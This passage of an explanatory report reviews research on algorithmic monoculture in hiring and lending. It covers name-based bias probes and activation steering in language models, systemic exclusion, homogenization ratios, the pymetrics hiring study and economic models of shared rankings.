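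These figures have limited relevance to lending decisions based on tabular data, because language models wrote all the documents and each decision was a forced choice between two named people.

### Equal approvals and what lies behind them

A model can also be given a person's name without the name affecting its decision. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested this with 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black one.

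Gemma 3 12B, a post-trained model from Google, approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, with only the application with the White name approved in 12 and only the one with the Black name in 10. These results are still compatible with a gap of up to about 0.7 percentage points in favour of White names.

Tripathy and Buckmann then examined Gemma's activations, the long lists of numbers that each of its 48 layers produces for the next layer to use. For every pair, they took the activations just before the model answers and subtracted those for the White name from those for the Black name. The average of these differences is a rough measure of what a racially associated name changes inside the model.

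This average difference grew in length from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies information about race and then suppresses it before answering. But the difference was only about 1% of the size of the activations, both in a middle layer and near its peak, so much of its growth between those two layers may have occurred because activations in general grew.

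To test whether the difference could affect decisions, they multiplied it by various amounts and added it to the activations for 32 approved applications with White names. In some middle layers, multiplying by 40 turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Shifting the activations for approved applications with Black names in the opposite direction, towards the White pattern, rarely led to refusals. For refused applications, shifting the activations in either direction rarely led to approvals.

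Adding the difference in late layers had little effect. But when Tripathy and Buckmann added the difference from a late layer to a middle one, multiplying it by only 10 reversed all 32 approvals. They infer that the late layers still contain information that could affect the decision, even though it no longer does so there. However, the late-layer difference is also a much longer vector, so the same multiplier produces a larger change.

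As a check, they repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The differences were much smaller and changed far fewer decisions, which suggests that the effect is specific to race. But smaller differences are also weaker interventions, so a comparison using differences of equal length would be more convincing.

The large multipliers also limit what the experiment shows about ordinary use. At its natural size, the difference between the names changed the decision in only 22 of 1,500 pairs, even though the model still contained information associated with race. Whether that information is a problem depends partly on how the lender uses the model. Tripathy and Buckmann found that a small amount of further training, or some instructions that never mentioned race, could produce a racial gap. A lender that changes its instructions or retrains its model should therefore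 repeat the test.

Two other models, Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, also treated the names equally. But in Qwen, the intervention was most effective on approved applications with Black names, the opposite of the result in Gemma. In Llama, it mostly made the answers incoherent. Equal treatment of names is therefore not evidence that the models work alike internally, and the hidden associations in Gemma and Qwen do not consistently disadvantage the same group.

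Llama 3.1 8B did much worse in *Hidden in the Reasons*, where it produced the largest gap in refusals, 20.6 points, between Hispanic and White neighbourhoods in New York. That mortgage audit never stated the applicant's race and changed only the neighbourhood's share of minority residents and its income relative to the metropolitan region, which the researchers matched to within 10%. A lender that tested the model only with names would have missed this gap. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies used different instructions and the neighbourhood audit used only applications that real lenders had refused. The share of minority residents is also an unusually direct proxy for race, and a lender could leave it off the form.

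Equal decisions may also hide differences in the reasons given for them. A model from the company Mistral refused applications from minority and White neighbourhoods at almost the same rate. But when it refused both versions of an application, it gave significantly more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version in 12 of 15 comparisons across states and groups. Those applicants would have more problems to fix before applying again, despite having the same finances.

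## People rejected by every decision maker

If five lenders share a bias and score without noise, a creditworthy applicant whom the bias pushes past the rejection threshold cannot get a loan from any of them. This is an example of systemic exclusion, which some papers call systemic rejection, where all or nearly all of the decision makers available to a person reject them. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* that the difference between no acceptances and one usually matters much more to a person than the difference between one and two. Average error rates do not capture this difference in importance.

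### From one bad refusal to a closed market

The best-known moral argument about systemic exclusion comes from *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2022). They begin with the premise that a single arbitrary refusal normally wrongs nobody, though many rejected applicants would dispute this.

Creel and Hellman call a rule arbitrary if, on the available evidence, it serves the decision maker's own aims badly. In one of their examples, the few graduates of Williams College in a training dataset all happen to have defaulted on their loans, so the model learns to refuse anyone who went there. The lender then loses good customers. But a graduate who complains that the rule is arbitrary is in effect saying the lender had a duty to make more money, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to think lenders owe applicants such a duty.

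Creel and Hellman recognize some cases in which a decision maker wrongs the person it judges. An employer who rejects a qualified applicant because of race wrongs that applicant, even if race happens to predict something the employer cares about. A lender that announces its criteria and then ignores them may wrong people who relied on the announcement, and criminal courts owe defendants accuracy. But Creel and Hellman do not include inconsistency among these cases. If a lender accepts one applicant and refuses another who is just as creditworthy, they conclude only that the lender could have a better rule. This view conflicts with the case for consistency, which treats such differences as a fault in themselves.

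The second premise is that an arbitrary rule can spread. If every lender buys the model that learned to refuse Williams graduates, they all refuse the same people. Separately built models can have the same effect if their developers train them on the same data, and good data is often scarce. Creel and Hellman cite research showing that medical deep-learning systems in the United States were trained disproportionately on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York.

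Third, being shut out of a whole field of opportunity, such as employment or credit, seriously harms people. Creel and Hellman do not defend this premise at length, but they note that very different moral theories support it. Exclusion may keep people from developing their abilities, reduce their autonomy, leave them among the worst off, or fix them at the bottom of a social hierarchy. The harm is greater when more of the market is closed and when the opportunity is more important.

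The final premise is that harm this serious needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, because it doesn't even benefit the company that uses it. The exclusion is therefore wrong, although each refusal on its own might have been acceptable.

The argument is less clear about who is responsible. Each lender can truthfully say that its refusal would have wronged nobody if the other lenders had used different rules. Toups and colleagues note that, in practice, companies usually can't see each other's decisions, and none has a reason to act alone because none is responsible for the combined result.

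### People whom everyone is right to refuse

One objection is that some people should be refused everywhere. Every competent lender will probably reject an applicant who has defaulted on four loans in the past two years, and they will be right to. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, accept that universal rejection can be justified and mention the bar exam, which people generally have to pass before any law firm can employ them as lawyers.

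Creel and Hellman reply that exclusion does the same harm whether the rule is good or bad. The only justification for a good rule may be that it helps the company achieve its aims, and they argue that this may not be enough when the exclusion is severe enough. The bar exam has a better justification, because it protects clients and because people who fail can usually retake it. Refusing the applicant with four defaults may also protect that person from further debt.

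The reply is more convincing for people whom a good rule misjudges. If every lender refuses 100 applicants who each have a 15% chance of default, because such loans lose money on average, about 85 people who would have repaid cannot get a loan. No model could avoid these errors, so no lender has acted arbitrarily. Whether the lenders' interests justify excluding all 100 depends on how much money they would lose and how badly the applicants need credit. Creel and Hellman's argument requires weighing these interests but provides no way to calculate the answer.

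In another of their examples, which is easier to settle, ten of 1,000 job applicants are qualified. One model selects all of the qualified applicants except Juan, and another selects all except Alice, so each model is right about 999 people. If every employer uses the first model, Juan can't get a job, even though employers would do equally well if some used the second. An employer's interest in accuracy therefore justifies using a good model, but it doesn't justify every employer using the same one.

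The computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect model misclassifies some people, so critics could always define those people as a group after the fact and call the model unfair to them. Creel and Hellman agree that a single misclassification is not unfair, but they are concerned about someone the system misclassifies again and again, an "algorithmic Job", after the biblical figure who suffers without deserving it.

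Every decision maker can also reject the same person by chance. Even if three lenders' errors are independent, all three will wrongly refuse a few of the same good applicants. Those applicants are no better off than people excluded by a shared model, so Creel and Hellman's point about harm applies to them as well. But making the lenders' models less alike would not help them.

### The homogenization ratio

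*Picking on the Same Person* introduces a way to measure how far exclusion exceeds chance. The homogenization ratio for k models is

H = (share of people whom all k models fail) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ),

where p₁ to pₖ are the models' individual failure rates. The denominator is the share that all the models would fail if their failures were independent. With three models that each err on 20% of people, it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three err on the same people, the observed share is 20% and the ratio is 25. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce.

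The highest possible ratio depends on the error rates. If three models all err on the same people, the ratio is 400 when each errs on 5% of people but only 4 when each errs on 50%. A ratio of 4 could therefore mean that the models always fail the same people or that they rarely do.

The ratio also doesn't measure how many people are excluded. Three models that each err on the same 2% of people have a ratio of 2,500 and exclude 2%, while three that each err independently on 40% have a ratio of 1 and exclude 6.4%. Someone concerned about harm should look first at the share of people excluded, then use the ratio to judge how much of that exclusion might come from the models' similarity.

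*Picking on the Same Person* uses the measure to test whether decision makers that share components, such as training data or a base model, produce more uniform outcomes. On standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more uniform. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for demographic groups, so comparing only groups would have missed part of it.

The results were mixed for foundation models, large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. The method of adaptation significantly affected how uniform the outcomes were, so two employers who build on the same foundation model will not necessarily reject the same people. These 2022 experiments used much weaker models than today's.

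### Commercial systems that failed the same cases

A year later, Toups and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial products. They used an existing record of predictions from 2020 to 2022 by nine systems, including ones from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three systems judged whether a text was positive or negative, three recognised emotions in faces, and three recognised spoken commands. In all 11 datasets, all three systems for the task failed on the same case more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

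The table shows four of these datasets. The expected rates and ratios follow from the error rates that Toups and colleagues report.

| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three fail, expected | All three fail, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial emotion (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Sentiment (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
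| Spoken commands (AMNIST) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 |

AMNIST has by far the highest ratio, but all three systems failed on only about one recording in 500. On the facial emotion dataset, where the ratio is lowest, all three failed on about one image in seven.

When one of the three systems improved, it was least likely to correct its errors on cases that all three had failed. Such cases made up 27% of the errors that an improving system could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system cut its error rate on the WAIMAI texts by 2.5 percentage points. It corrected its errors on 78 texts that all three systems had got wrong, but made new errors on 78 texts that the other two got wrong, so the number of texts that all three got wrong did not change. An improvement in one system's average accuracy may therefore not help people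 whom every system fails.

Some of these cases may simply be hard. Ten people had labelled each image in one of the facial emotion datasets, and the more they disagreed, the more often all three systems failed. But the systems also failed together on some images that nearly everyone labelled the same way. Toups and colleagues calculated that for difficulty alone to explain their results, about a quarter of the cases would have to be roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average, which they consider extreme.

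Differences in difficulty that large would raise the ratio substantially. If three models each err on 70% of the hard quarter of cases and 3.3% of the rest, their overall error rate is 20%. Even if their errors are independent within each type of case, all three fail on 8.6% of cases, about 11 times the 0.8% expected if errors were independent across all cases. A high ratio therefore doesn't prove that the models share a defect. Toups and colleagues reply that cases may be hard only for models with similar training data or designs, and that the consequences for the person are the same whatever the cause.

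They also studied 656 photographs of skin lesions, which two models and two dermatologists had classified as malignant or benign. The dermatologists' errors overlapped more than the models' did, so uniform failure is not unique to machines. But only the models' overlap varied significantly with skin tone. Both models were wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than they would be if their errors were independent for the darkest skin tones, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest. This result comes from two models and a few hundred photographs, so it is a reason to check for such differences elsewhere, but it doesn't show that they are common.

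### Hiring games at 156 employers

None of those systems decided whether a person got a job or a loan. The first large study of real applicants across many employers is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other companies. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Its agreement with the researchers let pymetrics remove confidential information from the paper but not veto the results.

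The models in this study were classifiers, not language models. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The classifier gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored 0.5 or above. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections, because employers with thousands of applications are unlikely to look further at applicants who were not recommended.

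Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. The 4% figure, which appears in the paper's abstract, represents only about 21 people. Most applicants (84%) applied to just one position that used pymetrics, and only 522 applied to exactly ten. Systemic rejection was more common than expected if decisions were independent for every number of applications, so this broader result is more secure.

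Bommasani and colleagues calculated that baseline by keeping each position's own rejection rate but assuming that its decisions were unrelated to those of the others. As a rough guide, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all four, and about one in 6,000 of those who applied to ten would be rejected by all ten.

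The researchers found 42 models that served positions at more than one company. A person who applied to two positions that shared a model got the same score twice, but very few applicants did this. Most of the overlap came from different models that used the same information, because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for any application in the next 330 days. Playing badly on one day could therefore affect all of a person's applications in that period.

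### Unsuitable or misjudged

The study doesn't measure how suitable the applicants were or how well the models predicted job performance, so it can't show whether the people rejected everywhere would have been good employees.

The comparison with chance uses an independence baseline that treats applicants as interchangeable. Suppose instead that a tenth of applicants are poor candidates whom each position rejects with probability 0.9, and that each position rejects everyone else with probability 0.364. The overall rejection rate is still 41.8%, but even if the positions judge applicants of each kind independently, all ten reject 3.5% of people, close to the observed 4%. The calculation is the same if the tenth are excellent candidates who happen to be bad at the games, so we can't distinguish the two cases from rejection rates alone.

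Bommasani and colleagues try to support their baseline with data from an earlier experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and recorded which ones got callbacks. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name and other personal characteristics as coming from one applicant. In these data, the rate of systemic rejection was close to the independence baseline, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.69). For applicants with four applications, the baseline was 33.3% and the observed rate was 28.9%. For those with 15, the figures were 1.6% and 1.9%.

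The researchers suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to having one company assess everyone. But Kline's applicants were invented, and the experiment was designed to make them equally appealing to employers apart from the characteristics under study. Even employers who agree strongly about real candidates would find few differences between these applicants to agree on, so their decisions would look independent. A better comparison would follow real applicants, who differ in experience and ability, through employers that do not share a screening company.

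The comparison also shows that the excess over chance is a poor measure of an applicant's prospects. Among Kline's applicants with ten applications, 3.2% received no callback, almost the same as the 4% in the pymetrics data. Kline's companies rejected far more applications (about 76%), so chance alone left many people without a callback. The outcomes are not equivalent, however, because a callback means that an employer contacted the applicant, while a pymetrics recommendation only puts the application in front of a recruiter.

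### How many applications it takes

People who are rejected everywhere may have applied to the wrong jobs. To test this, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run its models on applicants' stored game results, which would be impossible with human recruiters. They sampled 1,000 applicants and used 495 models to score each of the 939 who had usable results. No applicant was rejected by every model, and the least successful was recommended by 52.

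Nobody applies to every job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. They started with the models that had actually assessed each person and added every model that shared at least one applicant with any of those. This increased the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew a fixed number of models at random from each person's set and counted how often all the drawn models rejected that person.

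The rate of systemic rejection fell below 0.1% only when people applied to 25 positions, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. Only 19 of the 3.4 million applicants made 20 or more applications to positions that used pymetrics. Applicants probably applied to other jobs too, but the data do not include those outcomes. A person whom every pymetrics model rejected may still have found work with an employer that used another method.

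The figure of 25 is also an average over people with very different chances. If the applicant with only 52 recommendations applied to 25 of the 495 models at random, the chance that all 25 rejected them would be about 6%. For most people, it would be practically zero.

The study cannot show whether language models would produce the same pattern, and most evidence so far about exclusion by language models comes from simulations. However, a CV is like a set of stored game results in that it usually gives every employer much the same information.

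### Racial gaps that the total hides

Bommasani and colleagues also looked for racial gaps with the four-fifths rule, a test from US employment law. The test divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant, the selection has an adverse impact on that group. For example, if an employer selects 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75, and the employer fails the test if there are enough applicants for the difference to be statistically significant.

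Over all applications, pymetrics passed the four-fifths rule, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. It recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate was 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar results.

But US guidelines apply the test to each job, and a total over many jobs can hide large gaps. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply to each of two employers. The first selects 30 of the Black applicants and 50 of the White ones, for a ratio of 0.6. The second selects 70 of the Black applicants and 60 of the White ones. Together, the employers select 50% of the Black applicants and 55% of the White ones, a ratio of 0.91. A Black applicant who wants the first job doesn't benefit from the second employer's higher rate.

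When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of positions, on Asian applicants in 5.32%, and on White applicants in 0.46%. These figures cover only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and they are corrected for the number of tests, since some of several hundred positions would show an adverse impact by chance. The positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants received 25.87% of all applications from Black people. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced.

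The games include no questions about race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model it builds. The gaps arose anyway, which suggests that some features of the gameplay act as proxies for race or that the applicants differed from the people whose data pymetrics used to build and check the models. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected positions, although the gaps could be different among applicants who did not report it.

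The study reports racial gaps and systemic rejection separately, so it does not show whether Black applicants were more likely than others to be rejected everywhere. If they were, that would be closer to evidence of shared bias. A study of language models comes closer to answering this kind of question by reporting exclusion rates by age.

Adverse impact can be enough to start a legal investigation, even without evidence that the rejected applicants were suitable. It does not prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to show that the selection method serves a business need. The researchers could not tell whether pymetrics could have built models that met the same need with smaller gaps. In a 2025 executive order, President Trump questioned the principle that a selection method can be unlawful because of its effects alone. When the study appeared, it was unclear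 how the order would change employment law.

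## What agreement does to hiring and lending markets

Agreement can affect one applicant very differently from the market as a whole. When every employer rejects the same person, that person has no job, but the employers usually fill their vacancies with someone else, so the number of people in work may not change.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives an example in which a shared ranking doesn't change a candidate's chance of ending up jobless. Two firms each hire one person, one firm after the other, from three candidates, A, B and C. If the firms share a ranking and we know nothing about it, there are six equally likely orders, and C comes last and gets no job in two of them. If the firms rank separately, there are 36 equally likely pairs of rankings, and C gets no job in 12. One candidate has to miss out either way, and the chance that it is C is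 one in three in both cases.

Hedden and Raghavan conclude that exclusion is not a good objection to monoculture in hiring. Their reply to the moral argument about exclusion assumes that the number of jobs stays the same, and it does not settle whether the right people get them.

### Two firms and a better algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies the quality of the people hired. In its model, two firms each hire one candidate, and each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the recruiters make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

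Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, one firm after the other, and the candidates are worth 10, 6 and 2 to any employer. A recruiter ranks them correctly 80% of the time and otherwise puts the best candidate last, with the other two in the right order. An algorithm makes the same mistake 5% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, they both pass over the best candidate 5% of the time. If each firm uses its own recruiter and the recruiters err independently, both firms pass over the best candidate 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), because the second firm can still hire the best candidate when the first misses them. The two recruiters therefore choose slightly better people on average, although each is wrong four times as often as the algorithm.

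But neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiter. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires before it knows whether it will go first.

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 7.84 | 7.66 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 8.26 | 7.80 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both firms choose it, each gets 7.80 instead of 7.84. The market does best when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its recruiter, because both then miss the best candidate only 1% of the time.

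In this example, the algorithm makes both firms worse off only if its error rate is between 4% and about 7.7%. Below that range, the algorithm outperforms the two recruiters. Above it, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better by keeping its recruiter.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on each must still be better on average than the second candidate on the same list. The firm that hires second then does better on average by using its own independent ranking than by taking the next candidate on the shared list. Second, that firm must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because a weaker rival leaves better candidates behind.

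The conditions hold for some standard models of noisy ranking but not all. In the Plackett-Luce model, for example, sharing a ranking makes no difference. The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated are also small. The loss is about 4% in an example with three candidates, and in one with three firms and four candidates, the figures are 0.551 per firm compared with 0.552.

They left open how large the loss could get. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that firms choosing rankings in their own interest get at least half the total value that the best combination of rankings would give them. (This is a different Kleinberg.) The proof divides the people hired under the best combination into those whom an earlier firm has already hired in the actual market and those who are still available when their firm's turn comes. If the first group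 accounts for at least half the value, the actual market has that value too. Otherwise, the firms could expect at least half the value in total from switching, one at a time, to their rankings in the best combination. Since no firm gains by switching, they must already be getting at least that much.

The guarantee holds for any number of firms and rankings, but each ranking must be more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A strong bias against a group can break this condition, so the theorem limits the damage from shared noise but not from severe shared bias. Small violations weaken the guarantee gradually, but the loss has no upper bound if the violations are unlimited.

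### Many firms and many applicants

Peng and Garg (2024), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, extend the analysis to large markets with fewer posts than applicants, where applicants also choose between firms. A firm's score for an applicant is the applicant's true value plus noise, and the firms either share one score for each applicant or each have their own. Peng and Garg look for a stable matching, in which no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to what they have. In their model, all firms then have the same cutoff score, and each applicant joins their favourite firm among those where they pass it.

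The cutoff depends on how much the firms agree. Suppose ten firms have posts for half of the applicants, who are all equally good. If the firms share a score, the cutoff lets through the top 50%. If their scores were independent, the same cutoff would let 99.9% of applicants pass at least one firm, far more than the firms could hire. They would raise the cutoff until each firm let through only 6.7%, at which point about half of applicants would pass at least one (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). A shared score therefore lowers the cutoff at each firm and does not leave more people without a job.

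Agreement among models changes who gets the jobs. With independent scores, an applicant needs only one score above the cutoff. As the number of firms grows, strong applicants almost always get such a score and weak applicants almost never do, so the firms hire almost only the best applicants. With a shared score, one unlucky result shuts a strong applicant out everywhere, and adding firms doesn't help. Independent scores lose their advantage if very large errors are common enough, because the highest score then mostly reflects luck and hiring becomes close to random.

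Successful applicants do better under monoculture. Anyone who passes the shared cutoff passes it at every firm, so they can take the job they most want. Monoculture therefore makes some strong applicants more likely to get their first choice and also more likely to get nothing.

Extra applications lose their value too, because every firm gives the applicant the same score. When scores are independent, each application is another chance, which favours people who can afford to send many. Peng and Garg cite figures from the Common Application, a US system for applying to colleges, showing that students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

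Peng and Garg tested the theory on census records from Texas, with five simulated firms that each tried to hire 1,000 high earners from 13,593 people. They compared 50 sets of five models with similar accuracy. In 47 of the sets, firms that each used a different model hired more high earners than they would have if they had all shared any one of the five. In California, this was true of only 19 of the 50 sets, although using different models beat the average single model in 44. In all 50 Texas sets, applicants got jobs they liked better when the firms all used the same model.

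Each model in this test used a different pair of the ten census features, so the firms had different information. Employers who give the same CV to different language models would probably gain less from variety. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan, firms chose better people when they shared a score that averaged all their separate estimates than when each firm used its own. This suggests that monoculture hurts firms because the market uses less information, not because they agree.

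Employers learn how good a worker is only by hiring them, so a shared ranking can also keep employers from discovering their mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. They simulated 100 workers over 200 rounds of hiring, and every firm learned how all the hired workers performed. Firms that began with separate impressions of the workers did better than firms that began with a shared one, but firms did best when their shared impression pooled all the initial information.

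### A simulated market with language models

Kim and colleagues tested these predictions with the 20 language models whose résumé ratings they had found strongly correlated. In their first simulation, every firm had the same job description and interviewed the quarter of applicants that a language model rated highest. If 20 firms each picked a quarter of applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter.

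As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some of the résumés may have been a poor fit for the job, and any competent recruiter would have passed over them, so the 20% does not measure error. Real employers also have different jobs to fill, which would probably make them agree less.

This simulation counts interviews. In a second one, 60 applicants compete for 30 jobs at 30 firms, so the number hired doesn't depend on how much the firms agree. As Peng and Garg predicted, applicants who found a job got closest to their first choice when all the firms used the same model, and did worst when the firms chose at random. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

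In Peng and Garg's theory, extra applications don't help when firms share a score. They probably help here because each firm has only one post, so a decent applicant who loses a post to one better rival may still find one open at another firm.

The results for firms support the theory only in part. Kim and colleagues measured the quality of hires in a smaller market of 15 firms and 30 applicants, whom they had rated by hand. Among the markets with language models, firms were worst at hiring the highest-rated applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model. But the best results came from using the latest model of each of five companies, even though these models are more alike than a random mix. Higher accuracy can evidently outweigh a loss of variety. Likewise, the two recruiters above do worse than the algorithm once its error rate falls below 4%.

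### Competing for the same candidates

Stable matching assumes that a firm can move on to someone else when an applicant turns it down. In practice, firms can interview only a limited number of people, and a firm that uses its interviews on candidates who go elsewhere may not fill its posts. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) models this problem. In the model, all firms see the same score for each applicant, the probability that the applicant will pass an interview. An applicant with several offers accepts one at random.

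A shared ranking can reduce the number of people hired, even when firms would like to hire more. Suppose two firms can each interview 20% of applicants, and anyone who would pass at one firm would pass at the other. Each applicant's score is their chance of passing, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If both firms interview the top fifth, 90% of those people pass, so 18% of all applicants get a job. If the firms divide the top two fifths between them, 80% pass, so 32% of all applicants get a job.

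Firms have a reason to avoid interviewing the same candidates. If two firms interview a candidate who is certain to pass, each has a 50% chance of hiring that person, while a firm that is alone in interviewing someone with a score of 0.6 has a 60% chance. Baek and colleagues show that firms that take their rivals' choices into account always hire more people in total than firms that just interview the top scorers. The advantage is greatest when there are many firms with few interviews each. In every case the researchers calculated, firms that considered their rivals' choices made at least 87% as many hires as a central planner could have arranged.

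To do this, a firm has to know which applicants its rivals are interviewing. Baek and colleagues estimate that a firm would often need hundreds of observations to work this out from its own hiring records, so the hiring platform would have to provide the information. Leaving the decision to a language model might not help. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which people learned to choose differently from each other when the payoffs rewarded it, but language models kept making similar choices.

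### When the number of places is not fixed

A fixed number of places is a reasonable assumption for jobs, since a firm that needs five drivers will usually hire five. Hedden and Raghavan extend this assumption to credit. They argue that, to a first approximation, lenders have a fixed amount of money to lend and borrowers can take on a limited amount of debt, so monoculture should not exclude more people from credit than a variety of models would.

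But lenders often approve anyone whose risk is low enough. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of consumer credit, models mortgage approval this way, and creditworthy applicants are refused when noise pushes them to the wrong side of the threshold. Under such a rule, refusing one good applicant doesn't help any other. Suppose lenders break even at a default risk of 0.10, and a shared model wrongly gives a reliable applicant a score of 0.15. All the lenders refuse that applicant, but someone with a risk of 0.12 is still too risky to approve, so neither gets a loan.

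If two lenders each wrongly refuse 20 of 100 people who would all repay, 20 people cannot borrow when the lenders refuse the same people, but only four cannot when the lenders' errors are independent. If the same 100 people were competing for 80 jobs, 20 would miss out either way. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that independent models accept more people when the threshold is fixed, but object that this assumes extra jobs. Their objection holds for hiring, but lenders can sometimes make the extra loans.

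Independent errors in lenders' models, like noise, give both good borrowers and people who would default more chances of approval. Lenders as a whole could therefore be better off with a shared model, even though it shuts out more good borrowers.

Some lending, such as a government loan scheme with a yearly budget, is more like hiring, because money that one applicant doesn't get is available to the next. Public benefits vary in the same way. If the law entitles everyone who qualifies to a payment, a wrongful refusal saves the agency money but doesn't help any other claimant, but if an agency has a fixed number of flats, a flat wrongly refused to one household goes to another.

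Even in hiring, the early stages may have no fixed number of places. In Bommasani and colleagues' study of game-based screening, pymetrics recommended everyone who scored at least 0.5, so one applicant's low score did not get anyone else onto the list. The rejections in that study may therefore not have changed the number of people in work. Hedden and Raghavan add that reaching a human recruiter is often worth little to an applicant who doesn't then get the job.

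Agreement may also affect what successful applicants pay. An applicant approved by every lender can compare offers, which should lower the interest rate. But *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) finds that two firms can sustain higher prices when their pricing algorithms are correlated, because they undercut each other less. In its model, firms sometimes prefer a less accurate algorithm for this reason, and the most price-sensitive customers lose the most. If lenders also use similar models to set rates, borrowers may find little difference between their offers.

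### When firms agree more about one group

Agreement can be stronger for one group than for another. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) gives the example of two lenders that each have enough data on one group of borrowers to build their own models for it. Neither has enough data on a second group, so both buy the same model from another company. Suppose every model wrongly refuses 20% of good borrowers. Each lender then treats the groups equally. But if the lenders' own models make independent errors, only 4% of good borrowers in the first group are refused by both lenders, compared with 20% in the second.

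In general, the gap between the groups is

gap = √(β₁(1 − β₁)) × √(β₂(1 − β₂)) × |ρ₀ − ρ₁|,

where β₁ and β₂ are the two lenders' rates of wrongful refusal, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the correlations between their decisions about good borrowers in each group. In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.4 × 1, or 16 percentage points. Gradwohl and colleagues also ran experiments on loan records from Lending Club, an online lending company. Adjusting each model so that it treated the groups equally often widened the gap across the two lenders.

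Agreement can still disadvantage one group when the number of places is fixed. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2025), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, study colleges with a limited number of places that each rank two groups equally well overall. If the colleges agree more about applicants from one group, more members of that group end up without a place. The cutoffs also fall, which helps the other group, and the total number of people left out stays the same. An audit of each college or lender separately would find no difference in how it treats the two groups.

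## Tests that tell shared bias from justified agreement

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, 500 from group G and 500 from group H, and 300 in each group would repay. Five lenders' models all refuse the same 400 people and approve the rest. In case A, those 400 are the people who would default. In case B, the models refuse all 200 defaulters from G, 100 of the 200 defaulters from H, and 100 people from G who would have repaid.

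| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the five models | 100% | 100% |
| Applicants refused by all five | 400 | 400 |
| Refusals in G | 200 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Refusals in H | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
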